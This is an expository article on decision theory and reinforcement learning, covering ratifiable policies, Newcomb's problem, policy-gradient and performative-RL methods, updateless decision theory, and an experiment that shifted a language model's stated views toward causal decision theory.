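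The proof supposes that the learner's policy settles down. Because the learner keeps trying every act, its estimates approach the acts' rewards under the settled policy. Suppose this policy takes an act with a lower reward than another. The estimates will eventually reflect the difference, and from then on the learner will take the worse act only when it explores, which happens less and less often. Its probability of taking that act therefore goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the settled policy takes it. The same reasoning applies if the policy never takes the better act, because exploration would reveal that act's higher reward and the learner would start taking it.

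The argument doesn't depend much on how the learner forms its estimates. Bell and colleagues show that three standard update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) make the estimates accurate in the limit, provided that the learner explores forever, the learning rates shrink suitably and small changes in policy cause only small changes in the environment. The argument also covers a neural network that estimates the rewards, if its estimates become accurate.

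That last requirement, continuity, also guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists. If the predictor instead uses a sharp cutoff, there may be no such policy. Suppose an agent must hide in one of two places, and a searcher looks wherever the agent is more likely to be, choosing the first place if the odds are even. Whatever the agent's probabilities are, the searcher is certain to look in one particular place, so hiding in the other is better. But if the agent always hides in the other place, the searcher looks there instead, so no policy is strongly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the code repeatedly.

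The term *ratifiable* comes from philosophy. Ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and hold roughly that a decision is rational only if the act has the highest expected utility given that the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the random draw from it as the act. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it only concerns which policies learners can end up with.

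Ratifiable policies can be good or bad for the learner. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows the learner's policy, the ratifiable policy is to mix the three moves equally. This is also the best policy, and some value-based learners find it. Suppose instead that a learner plays a coordination game against an opponent with the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, but so are always choosing *b* and choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which earns only 2/3 on average. A learner that has settled on *b* has no reason to switch, because it would get nothing by choosing *a* while its opponent chooses *b*.

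### If exploration stops

A learner that stops exploring may never find out that another act would pay more. Its final policy then only has to be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the acts it takes with positive probability pay the same under that policy, whatever the other acts would pay.

A policy that always takes the same act, such as always one-boxing, is automatically weakly ratifiable because it has no second act to compare. A learner that starts with estimates of 10 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and never explores, will one-box forever. It finds the box full in every round and never corrects its mistaken estimate for two-boxing. It earns 10 a round, while a learner that has accurate estimates and has settled on two-boxing earns 5.

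This isn't a general argument for giving up exploration, because without exploration the learner's starting estimates and early luck determine which policy it keeps. If the same learner had started with the two estimates swapped, it would two-box forever and earn 5.

Some optimal policies aren't even weakly ratifiable. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a learner takes the first of two acts with probability *p*. The acts pay

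- first act: 1 − 100(*p* − ½)²
- second act: −100(*p* − ½)²

The learner loses heavily unless *p* is close to a half. The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. But the first act always yields 1 more than the second, so a learner that explores forever can settle only on always taking the first act, and that policy earns −24. The loss from always taking the better act is far greater here than in Newcomb's problem.

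### Learners that never settle

The theorem describes where a learner can converge if it converges. Bell and colleagues use an old story, *Death in Damascus*, to show that some learners don't converge. Death will come tomorrow for a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. In their version, Death knows the man's probabilities but not his random draw, so if the man stays in Damascus with probability *p*, Death goes there with probability *p*. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, so the expected value of staying is 10(1 − *p*) and the expected value of fleeing is 10*p*.

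If *p* is above a half, fleeing is better, and if it is below a half, staying is better. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½. This is also the best policy, with an average of 5. (In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that never randomises is always among the best.)

An ε-greedy learner can't randomise evenly, because it always favours one act. With 10% exploration, a learner that favours Damascus finds that staying averages 1 and fleeing averages 9, so it switches to Aleppo, where it finds the reverse and switches back. Spending half its days in each city over the years doesn't help, because Death knows which city it currently favours. Its average payoff is 1.8, compared with 5 for a fair coin, and falls towards zero as it explores less.

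The problem arises when an agent can't randomise evenly, and it can affect agents that deliberate as well as those that learn. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) observes that a causal agent that can't randomise at all may have no ratifiable policy, or only policies that expose it to a sure loss across a series of bets.

A softmax learner can do better because it gives similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*a* on average and Damascus is worth 10*a*. These are equal when *a* is 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average of about 6.7. Bell and colleagues chose this variant so that the learner's initial habit of choosing each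 city about half the time would not be mistaken for success.

The experiments varied how quickly the temperature fell by setting it to *n*^−α in round *n*, with a larger α giving faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and Bell and colleagues counted it as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. A learner that always went to Aleppo would have an estimate of 5. They ran 20,000 trials at each of a range of α values, and 510,000 at each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success curve has a kink. The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

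Slow cooling probably helps because it makes the learner's choices less sensitive to small changes in its estimates. A softmax learner chooses Aleppo twice as often as Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by 0.69 times the temperature. After 5,000 rounds, that difference is about 0.05 with α at 0.3, but about 0.01 with α at 0.5. At 0.5, a single lucky or unlucky reward can make the learner choose one city almost every time.

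Even slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem, the *Repellor Problem*, whose only ratifiable policy takes each act a third of the time. Near that policy, acts that the learner takes slightly more often also yield slightly higher rewards, so a softmax learner that gets close tends to move away again. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never converges in this problem.

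They suspect the same of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. They have no proof, but in five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy learners kept cycling between moves, and the ε-greedy learners' cycles grew longer as the game went on. Failing to converge may benefit the learner here, because mixing the moves equally is ratifiable but loses 3 a round on average, while a learner that plays almost nothing but rock for a long stretch mostly draws.

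### One-boxing without settling on it

Under the theorem, a learner that explores forever cannot converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't follow that such a learner will mostly two-box, because it may not converge at all.

Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores 1% of the time and estimates the value of each act by averaging all the rewards that act has yielded. It currently favours one-boxing, with an estimate near 9.9. Its occasional two-boxing yields 14.9 on average, so its estimate for two-boxing rises above 9.9 and it switches. The box is now nearly always empty, so two-boxing yields only 5.1 on average and its estimate falls back below 9.9. The learner rarely one-boxes during this period, so its estimate for one-boxing barely falls. It therefore returns to one-boxing, and the cycle repeats.

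The average reward for two-boxing can stay near 9.9 only if roughly half of the two-boxing rounds give a reward of 14.9 and half give 5.1. So for each time the learner two-boxes by exploring, it also does so about once in a bad period, which makes about two rounds in a hundred. Its average reward is about 9.9. If exploration slowly falls to zero, the share of one-boxing can approach 100% even though the learner never stops switching back and forth.

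This is consistent with what Bell and colleagues prove about the long-run share of choices that go to each act when exploration fades. If two acts both keep a positive share, always taking one must yield the same reward as always taking the other. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so only one of the two acts can keep a positive share. Their conditions allow that act to be one-boxing, because always two-boxing yields less.

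However, this escape depends on where the learner starts and on its policy jumping from one extreme to the other. A learner that begins by favouring two-boxing has estimates of about 0.1 for one-boxing and 5.1 for two-boxing, so it has no reason to switch. A softmax learner with a small learning rate changes its probabilities gradually, and two-boxing pays 5 more at every point as the probability of one-boxing falls.

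With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and 10% exploration, a run of empty boxes eventually ends the cycle by pulling the estimate for one-boxing below 6, which is about where the estimate for two-boxing settles once the learner favours two-boxing. The learner then keeps two-boxing while its estimate for one-boxing sinks towards 1. To switch back, it would need about six to eight full boxes in a row on the rounds when it explores one-boxing, and each box has only a one in ten chance of being full. Most of these learners therefore spend most of their time two-boxing, but for some of them the way they explore matters as much as the payoffs.

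### A language model trained against its own copies

The learners above keep a table of two or three numbers. A large language model can also discuss decision theory, so training might change the views it expresses as well as its choices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment from August 2026 that tested this on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. ("RL" is short for reinforcement learning.)

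The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market vendors each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "Newcomb", but the model reliably recognised the structure. Each instance gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

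With these payoffs, the game is Newcomb's problem with a policy-based predictor in another form. If the model cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns 2*p*. Multiplying both by 5 and adding 5 gives 10*p* and 10*p* + 5, the amounts for one-boxing and two-boxing. (Half of the prompts gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. In those, the best policy would cooperate only about 56% of the time.)

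At each training step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt. They scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, then subtracted the group's average score. Training made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15, or about 0.47. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, and scores (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6. The group average is 0.75. Cooperators score 0.28 below the average and defectors score 0.85 above it, so training discourages cooperation and encourages defection, and the next groups will tend to contain more defectors.

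| Cooperators out of 16 | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Defectors score 1.13 more than cooperators at every stage, and the average score falls as defectors replace cooperators. The average is 1 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects. In both cases every score equals the average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

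Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply, because this kind of training adjusts the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating the reward of each act. But it also pushes the model toward defecting, for a similar reason. All 16 answers come from the same policy, so comparing them shows what defecting gains when the policy is held fixed and leaves out the policy's effect on the opponent.

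The researchers trained a small set of added weights for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour stopped changing. At the first step, Kimi began its answer to the vendor prompt with the dominance argument for slashing the price, but then reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice as it did, and held the price. By step 70, it reasoned that identical copies would both accept the dominance argument, and it slashed the price.

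### How far the change spread

The researchers then asked the model which decision theory is correct, without mentioning any game. In 1,000 samples, its answer was CDT 3.4 times as often as before training, a difference far too large to be sampling noise.

They also used DTBench, a 2024 benchmark by Caspar Oesterheld and others. Its attitudes section has 130 questions, and a model's answer to each can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 moved the other way. If moves in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split this lopsided would be about five in a million. One more answer moved from neither theory to CDT. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about 32% of the questions where the model had agreed only with EDT.

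Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 involved a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates. The remaining 3 answered abstract questions, but both of the answers that moved towards EDT did too. The benchmark is good evidence that the change spread to other decision problems, but weak evidence that it spread to abstract questions. The claim about abstract views relies mostly on the open question about the correct theory.

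The model's new answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 samples both before and after training, and it seemed to reason its way to agreeing that cooperation is rational. When a benchmark question mentioned that users of the forum favoured one-boxing by about nine to one, the share of answers for CDT rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, but the model still chose EDT most of the time.

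General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the change. DTBench also tests whether a model can reason correctly about decision theory, and the trained model still answered just under 90% of those questions correctly. The researchers described any decline as extremely small.

### Replies to the experiment

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier, though there might also be far more of it. Later training might easily override the effect. An earlier exploratory run gave broadly similar results, but no replication on another model seems to have appeared yet.

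Several readers of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* thought the rise in defection was unsurprising. One said that rewarding models for doing better than their peers will of course make them defect. The researchers agreed, and said they were interested in the change in the model's stated views. Another reader took the falling average as a sign of broken training. The reply was that standard training methods improve a policy against copies that they treat as fixed, so a model can get better against its old opponents while everyone's average falls.

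One of the replies suggested reinforcing a team's total points instead, as AI companies probably do when they train groups of agents to work together. In the group with 12 cooperators, the two players' combined points would average 1.73 for a cooperator and 0.8 for a defector, so training would encourage cooperation rather than defection. Meyer and colleagues' simulated robots likewise learned to repair the wells once each received the sum of both rewards.

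Another reader doubted that questions like these reveal a model's real preferences, since its answers may reflect what the user seems to want to hear. This is a fair worry about any single answer, but it is less of a problem when comparing the same model's answers to the same question before and after training, because the cues about the user don't change.

A more awkward objection is that EDT can also recommend defecting in these games. An agent that knows its own probability of cooperating learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, so EDT recommends defecting. Uncertainty about that probability may not change the recommendation. The researchers note that an evidential agent that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely should defect. If it cooperates, it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, which makes cooperating worth 1/3. If it defects, it expects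 its copy to cooperate with probability 1/3, which makes defecting worth 2/3. EDT recommends cooperating only to an agent that thinks its probability of cooperating is likely to be close to 0 or 1. The model's choices in training therefore can't show which theory it followed. Its written reasoning and its answers on the benchmark are better evidence.

So far, more capable models have tended to be less favourable to CDT, which is odd if ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. One of DTBench's developers replied that companies probably haven't yet done much training of the relevant kind. Another possible explanation is that a model's choices differ from its stated views, and one reader asked for a benchmark that tests choices.

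The researchers suggest that a model could resist the pressure by working out which policy it would want every copy to follow, and then following it. With the payoffs used in half of the prompts, such a model would always cooperate. Every group would then contain 16 cooperators, so training would have no defection to reinforce. Bell and colleagues' point about exploration applies here too, since always cooperating is weakly ratifiable and can last as long as nobody tries anything else.

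Changing the payoffs could break this defence. If a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 2, the best policy for all the copies is to cooperate 75% of the time, which earns 1.125 on average, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Some answers in each group will defect and score above the average, so training will push the model towards defection unless it can hold its probabilities steady. A language model may not be able to randomise reliably in its own reasoning, and the researchers think it could be dangerous to teach it how. They suggest giving it an outside source of random numbers instead.

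## The view that agents should evaluate policies and not single acts

A learner that compares acts can drift towards two-boxing while its average reward falls. An agent can avoid this by working out the average reward it would get from following each policy, given how the predictor would respond, and adopting the policy with the highest average. With payoffs of 10 and 5 and a policy-based predictor that makes no errors, the agent always one-boxes, since this earns 10 a round, compared with 5 for always two-boxing.

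The argument for this rule is that an agent can't two-box more often without changing its policy. Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, but an agent that switches from always one-boxing to always two-boxing loses 10 a round from the opaque box and gains 5 from the transparent one.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful days are better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully. Once other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they may cut the cars off more often, making journeys even longer and reducing the safety benefit. The daily experiment measured the two styles accurately, but only among drivers who didn't know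 which style to expect.

### Updateless decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) applies the same idea to agents that observe something before they act. The agent considers every policy for responding to its possible observations, and judges each one by the beliefs it had before observing anything. It then does what the best policy prescribes for what it observes. The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't use the observation to revise its judgement of which policy is best.

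Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. The predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect $11,000. Under UDT, an agent that sees a full box should therefore leave the $1,000 behind, although under both CDT and EDT it should take it. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset, is similar.

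### Christiano's claim about policy search

Some reinforcement learners already seem to evaluate policies instead of single acts. In *direct policy search*, a learner tries policies over whole episodes (complete runs of a task) and keeps the ones that score well, without needing to estimate the value of each act.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, claimed that for learners that forget, direct policy search over independent episodes is "the same as UDT (not CDT)". He was commenting on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a short forum post by IAFF-User-111. He argued that in most models of reinforcement learning, the policy affects the world only through the agent's acts, so CDT, EDT and UDT all lead to the same choices. An agent that keeps no record of its past states might be an exception, because its policy also affects what it should believe about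 which state it is in.

For example, suppose each episode takes a learner to the same junction twice, and on the second visit it can't remember the first. It gets a reward of 2 if it goes left both times, 1 if it goes right both times and nothing otherwise. If it normally goes right and considers one visit at a time, going left looks like a mistake, because it would get nothing instead of 1. If it compares whole policies, it chooses left, because always going left gets 2 and always going right gets 1.

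The episodes have to be independent so that each score reflects only the policy that produced it. If what the learner did in one episode changed the rewards in the next, a policy could score well because of what an earlier policy did.

The search also has to include policies far from the current one. If the learner goes left with probability *p* on each visit, it earns 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)² on average. When *p* is below a third, going left slightly more often lowers this average, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps will end up always going right, even though UDT would still recommend left.

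IAFF-User-111 replied to Christiano that the model in the post gave the probability of a whole course of events under each policy, so it could include correlations that don't pass through the agent's acts. Christiano agreed. A policy-based predictor creates such a correlation because it fills the box in response to the policy rather than the act. Whether policy search behaves like UDT depends on how the learner estimates the effect of changing its policy.

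### What the usual gradient leaves out

Many learners search for a better policy by *policy gradient*. They estimate how the average reward would change if they altered their probabilities slightly, and then take a small step in the direction that seems to raise it. In Newcomb's problem with the smaller payoffs, one-boxing earns 10*p* on average, two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, and the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5*p*. The slope is +5, so raising *p* by 0.1 raises the average by 0.5. This slope is the sum of two effects:

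- A higher *p* replaces some two-boxing with one-boxing. With the prediction held fixed, this changes the average at a rate of 10*p* − (10*p* + 5) = −5.
- A higher *p* also makes a full box more likely in every round, whichever act the agent takes. This changes the average at a rate of *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = +10.

The standard method estimates only the first effect. The learner plays some rounds with its current policy, multiplies each reward by 1/*p* if it one-boxed or by −1/(1 − *p*) if it two-boxed, and averages the results. On average this gives

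*p* × 10*p*/*p* − (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5)/(1 − *p*) = −5.

The formula is correct when the policy affects rewards only through the acts. Here it gives the wrong sign, and more rounds under the same policy won't correct the sign, because the box is equally likely to be full after either act.

Suppose the learner one-boxes 70% of the time and changes *p* by 0.01 times the estimated slope. Its first step lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.65 and its average reward from 8.5 to 8.25. After fourteen such steps, it always two-boxes and earns 5. With the correct slope, it would have raised *p* to 0.75 and eventually always one-boxed.

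Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, but left policy-gradient methods for later work. In this problem, at least, the standard gradient leads to the same ratifiable policy, always two-boxing. The twin prisoner's dilemmas used to train Kimi K2.6 have the same structure. In the version where a lone defector gets 2 points, a model that cooperates with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, so the true slope is +1. Comparing acts gives a slope of −1 because it omits the +2 that comes from the twin's probability of cooperating changing too.

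Christiano's forgetful learner doesn't have this problem. What happens at the junction depends only on which way the learner turns, so the standard gradient gives the correct slope. His claim therefore holds for forgetful learners that search thoroughly enough, but it doesn't extend to a learner that uses the standard gradient against a policy-based predictor.

### Adding the policy's effect on the environment

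Performative reinforcement learning is the study of learning in environments that respond to the learner's policy. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues introduced the subject under that name in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One goal is to find a performatively stable policy, meaning that no other policy would do better in the environment that the stable policy brings about. The other is to find a performatively optimal policy, which earns the most once its effect on the environment is counted. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only stable policy, and always one-boxing is the only optimal one.

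Early methods were designed to find stable policies, usually by repeatedly retraining the learner in the environment its last policy had produced. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) extends this to a class of games with several learners, and proves that if each follows its own policy gradient, the learners get close to a stable equilibrium at some point in training.

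More recent methods aim for the optimum. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove in *Performative Policy Gradient* that the full gradient is the standard one plus terms for how the policy changes the rewards and the transitions between states. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so the only extra term is the one for rewards, which is the missing +10.

The same paper splits the gap between two policies in a similar way, comparing a learner that always two-boxes with one that always one-boxes. The two-boxing learner earns 5. One-boxing would earn 0 while the predictor still expected two-boxing, and 10 once it expected one-boxing. Switching acts therefore loses 5 and the change in the prediction gains 10, for an overall gain of 5.

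To use the full gradient, a learner needs to know how strongly the environment responds to its policy. Basu and colleagues include this response in their estimate as a differentiable formula. A learner that knew only its own acts and rewards would have to find the +10 some other way.

They tested the method in a simulated grid world and averaged the results over 20 runs of 1,000 steps each. Its return rose from about 0 to about 18, while two older methods that seek stable policies made no notable progress. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the guarantee allows the learner to fall short of the optimum by about 10, the most any policy could earn in total.

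Learning the response from data can also fail. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) studies people who change a feature of themselves to get a better decision from a policy. The standard gradient method got stuck at a stable policy with a simple cutoff. One method meant to account for people's responses did about as badly, apparently because it failed to learn how they behave.

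### Testing whole policies

A learner can find the full slope without a model of the predictor by trying slightly different policies and comparing their results. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, change the current policy a little in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and run each version in the environment it brings about. The difference in reward, divided by the difference in policy, estimates the slope in that direction.

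Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem currently one-boxes 70% of the time and tests policies of one-boxing 80% and 60% of the time. The result depends on whether the predictor responds to the test policies.

| | Predictor responds to each test policy | Predictor still forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at *p* = 0.8 | 9 | 8 |
| Average reward at *p* = 0.6 | 8 | 9 |
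| Estimated slope | +5 | −5 |

In the right-hand column, the learner has tested whole policies but still gets the answer that comes from comparing acts. This would happen if the predictor had read the program before the tests and knew that it would use 80% and 60% equally often, but not when it would use each. The self-driving car's daily experiment had the same flaw, because the other drivers didn't know which style the car was using that day.

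The predictor may also respond only partly to a change in policy. If its forecast moves by a fraction *k* of the change, the estimated slope is −5 + 10*k*, which is positive when *k* exceeds a half. For a predictor with accuracy α, *k* is 2α − 1, so the learner moves towards one-boxing when α is above 0.75, the same threshold as for an action-matching predictor with these payoffs. A history-based predictor can also meet this condition if the learner keeps each policy long enough for the record to reflect it.

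Testing policies takes many rounds. In the left-hand column of the table, individual rewards vary so much that the learner would need about 200 rounds at each setting for the difference of 1 to be twice its standard error. The learner also can't test a probability above 1, so if it always tests 0.1 in each direction, the highest probability it can use as a starting point is 0.9, which earns 9.5.

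Chen and Huang prove that their method reaches an optimal policy if the learner's bonus for randomising is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the learner. The bonus makes the mathematics easier but changes which policy is optimal. In Newcomb's problem, a bonus with weight λ makes the best probability of one-boxing 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)), which is over 0.9999 when λ is 0.5 but only 0.73 when λ is 5. The problem is simple enough to solve without the bonus, because the average reward rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, so a learner that follows the true slope will approach always one-boxing.

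A learner could instead estimate reward as a function of the policy. If it averaged rewards of 6, 7.5 and 9 when one-boxing with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it could fit the line 5 + 5*p* and predict a reward of 10 for always one-boxing, which it had never tried. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on learning such functions and say this approach would in principle avoid the failures they found, but that it remains to be seen how practical it is.

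### A program that one-boxes without learning

The program that Aryal and colleagues built calculates the expected reward of each policy in a grid of candidates, chooses the best policy and draws an act from it. It then passes both the policy and the act to the simulated environment, so the predictor doesn't have to infer the policy from the program's behaviour.

With 10 in a full opaque box and 1 in the transparent box, a policy that one-boxes with probability *p* against a predictor of accuracy α earns

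10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

The slope is 20α − 11, which is positive when the accuracy α exceeds 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. At 0.5, one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 6. At 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program switched acts at this threshold and earned the highest possible average on either side of it.

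The program is infra-Bayesian, which means it can use several models of the world without assigning probabilities to them. It scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever model is worst for that policy. In the Newcomb experiment it had only one model, so each policy's score was its expected reward under that model. The program one-boxed because its calculation included the policy's effect on the forecast. An ordinary program that maximised the same formula would have made the same choices.

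Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the program learned nothing about the predictor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner would discover the right model.

The learner would have to vary its policy to discover how strongly the predictor responds to it. If the learner one-boxes half the time, the formula makes the box full half the time at every accuracy α from 0.5 to 1, so it would learn nothing about α even from a million rounds. If it always one-boxes, the share of full boxes is α itself. The learner could measure the predictor's response by comparing how often the box is full under two different policies.

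The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the coordination game, including some policies that require randomising. In the coordination game, a program that compares policies chooses 2 over 1, whereas a learner that compares acts can get stuck at 1.

### If the best policy requires a worse act

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these calculations and still object to the rule, because the best policy may require an act that is worse for the agent when the time comes. An agent that always one-boxes against a perfect predictor takes 10 when it could take 15, so its policy isn't ratifiable. The objection is stronger when the boxes are transparent, since UDT then requires the agent to leave money that it can see and that nobody will take away.

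The objection also applies to the gradient. The missing +10 comes from the policy's effect on the prediction. After the predictor has filled the box, changing the policy can't have that effect in the current round. On this view, the standard gradient of −5 correctly measures the effect of a change once the prediction is fixed.

Proponents reply that an agent's policy includes what it does when it reaches the boxes. If an agent plans to one-box but always changes its mind, its policy is two-boxing, and a predictor that reads its policy correctly leaves the opaque box empty. So no agent can collect 15 in every round from such a predictor.

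Occasional two-boxing also reduces an agent's expected earnings. If the agent two-boxes in one round out of 100, *p* is 0.99. It gains 5 in that round, but the chance of a full box is 0.01 lower in all 100 rounds, which costs it 10. It earns 995 on average over the 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 if it always one-boxes.

The causal theorist can answer that this shows the disadvantage of being an agent that sometimes two-boxes. By the time the agent faces any particular box, it has either suffered that disadvantage or not, and taking the extra 5 won't change it. A defender of policy evaluation will say that the agent shouldn't consider one box in isolation, because the reasoning that leads it to take the 5 here is part of the policy that the predictor has read, and would lead it to do the same elsewhere.

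Advocates of UDT and causal decision theorists can agree about anyone who sets the policy before the predictor reads it. An engineer who chooses *p* for a program causes the later predictions, so under CDT she should also set it to 1, just as an agent should bind itself before the prediction if it can. The same is true of a learner that adjusts *p* between rounds, if the predictor reads the new value each time. The two sides still disagree about an agent that decides after the prediction. Advocates of UDT say it should follow the policy that was best from the outset, while causal decision theorists say it should take both boxes.

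## Whether a choice can affect the prediction, and what would show it

Both sides of the dispute over policies and acts assume that an agent at the boxes can no longer affect the prediction, but the agent may not be sure of this. For example, the predictor might be a fraud who fills the box after watching the choice. Under CDT, the agent should weigh such possibilities by how likely it thinks they are, and with a million dollars at stake, even an unlikely one can matter.

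### How little it takes

Let *c* be the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that its choice affects the prediction. If it does, the box will be full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing. If it doesn't, the box is full with probability *q* whatever the agent does.

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*c* + 1,000,000*q*(1 − *c*)
- Two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000*q*(1 − *c*)

The terms containing *q* cancel, so CDT recommends one-boxing when *c* exceeds 0.001. An agent that follows CDT and is 99.8% sure it can't affect the box should still one-box, because the 0.2% chance that it can is worth $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 it gives up.

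If the influence is imperfect and one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1 − *a* to *a*, the condition becomes *c*(2*a* − 1) > 0.001. With the smaller payoffs of 10 and 5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the agent would have to think influence more likely than not.

### A predictor that may move second

*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a predictor that moves before the agent about half the time. Otherwise it waits for the choice and fills the box only if the agent one-boxes. If the agent knows nothing else, the probability *c* that the choice affects whether the box is filled is 0.5. One-boxing then has an expected value $499,000 higher than two-boxing.

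Bostrom then adds a metapredictor, which is very good at predicting both the agent and the predictor. It tells the agent that either the agent will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the predictor has already moved. An agent that expects to two-box should think its choice will determine the contents, which is a reason to one-box. But if it expects to one-box, it should think the contents are already settled, which is a reason to two-box. Bostrom says that a causal agent's reasoning never settles on a choice, while someone who ignores causation takes one box and gets the million.

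The agent's reasoning can reach a stable point. Suppose the metapredictor is never wrong, and the agent gives probability *t* to its own two-boxing. Its credence that the predictor has yet to move is also *t*, so one-boxing is better by 1,000,000*t* − 1,000. This is positive when *t* is above 0.001 and negative when it is below. An agent that gradually adjusts its expectations will therefore settle at *t* = 0.001, where it is almost certain that it will one-box and CDT ranks the two acts equally. Some causal decision theorists hold that an agent should deliberate until it reaches such a point.

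### Choices that reach back in time

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, note that the prediction in Newcomb's problem can come after the choice, as long as the contents of the box don't causally depend on the choice. For example, a predictor could make its forecast an hour after the choice, using a brain scan taken the day before the choice, and the choice would not affect the forecast.

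A choice could affect an earlier prediction if causation can run backwards. The predictor might perceive the future directly, or receive messages from people in the future who have seen the choice. One-boxing would then cause the box to be full, and CDT would recommend it.

By the philosopher James Joyce's definition, an agent in a Newcomb problem must believe that its act won't affect the prediction. The philosopher Huw Price replies that this is only a matter of terminology. The definition settles which cases count as Newcomb problems, but it doesn't settle what an agent facing an uncannily accurate predictor should believe. To justify two-boxing, the agent would also need to be more than 99.8% confident that its act won't affect the prediction.

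Nikk Effingham argues that information from the future can give a causal agent reason to act like an evidential one. In one of his examples, the agent hopes to find a statue at an archaeological dig. A newspaper from tomorrow, probably genuine, reports that someone with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and the agent values the statue more than a thumb, so Effingham thinks the agent should cut one off.

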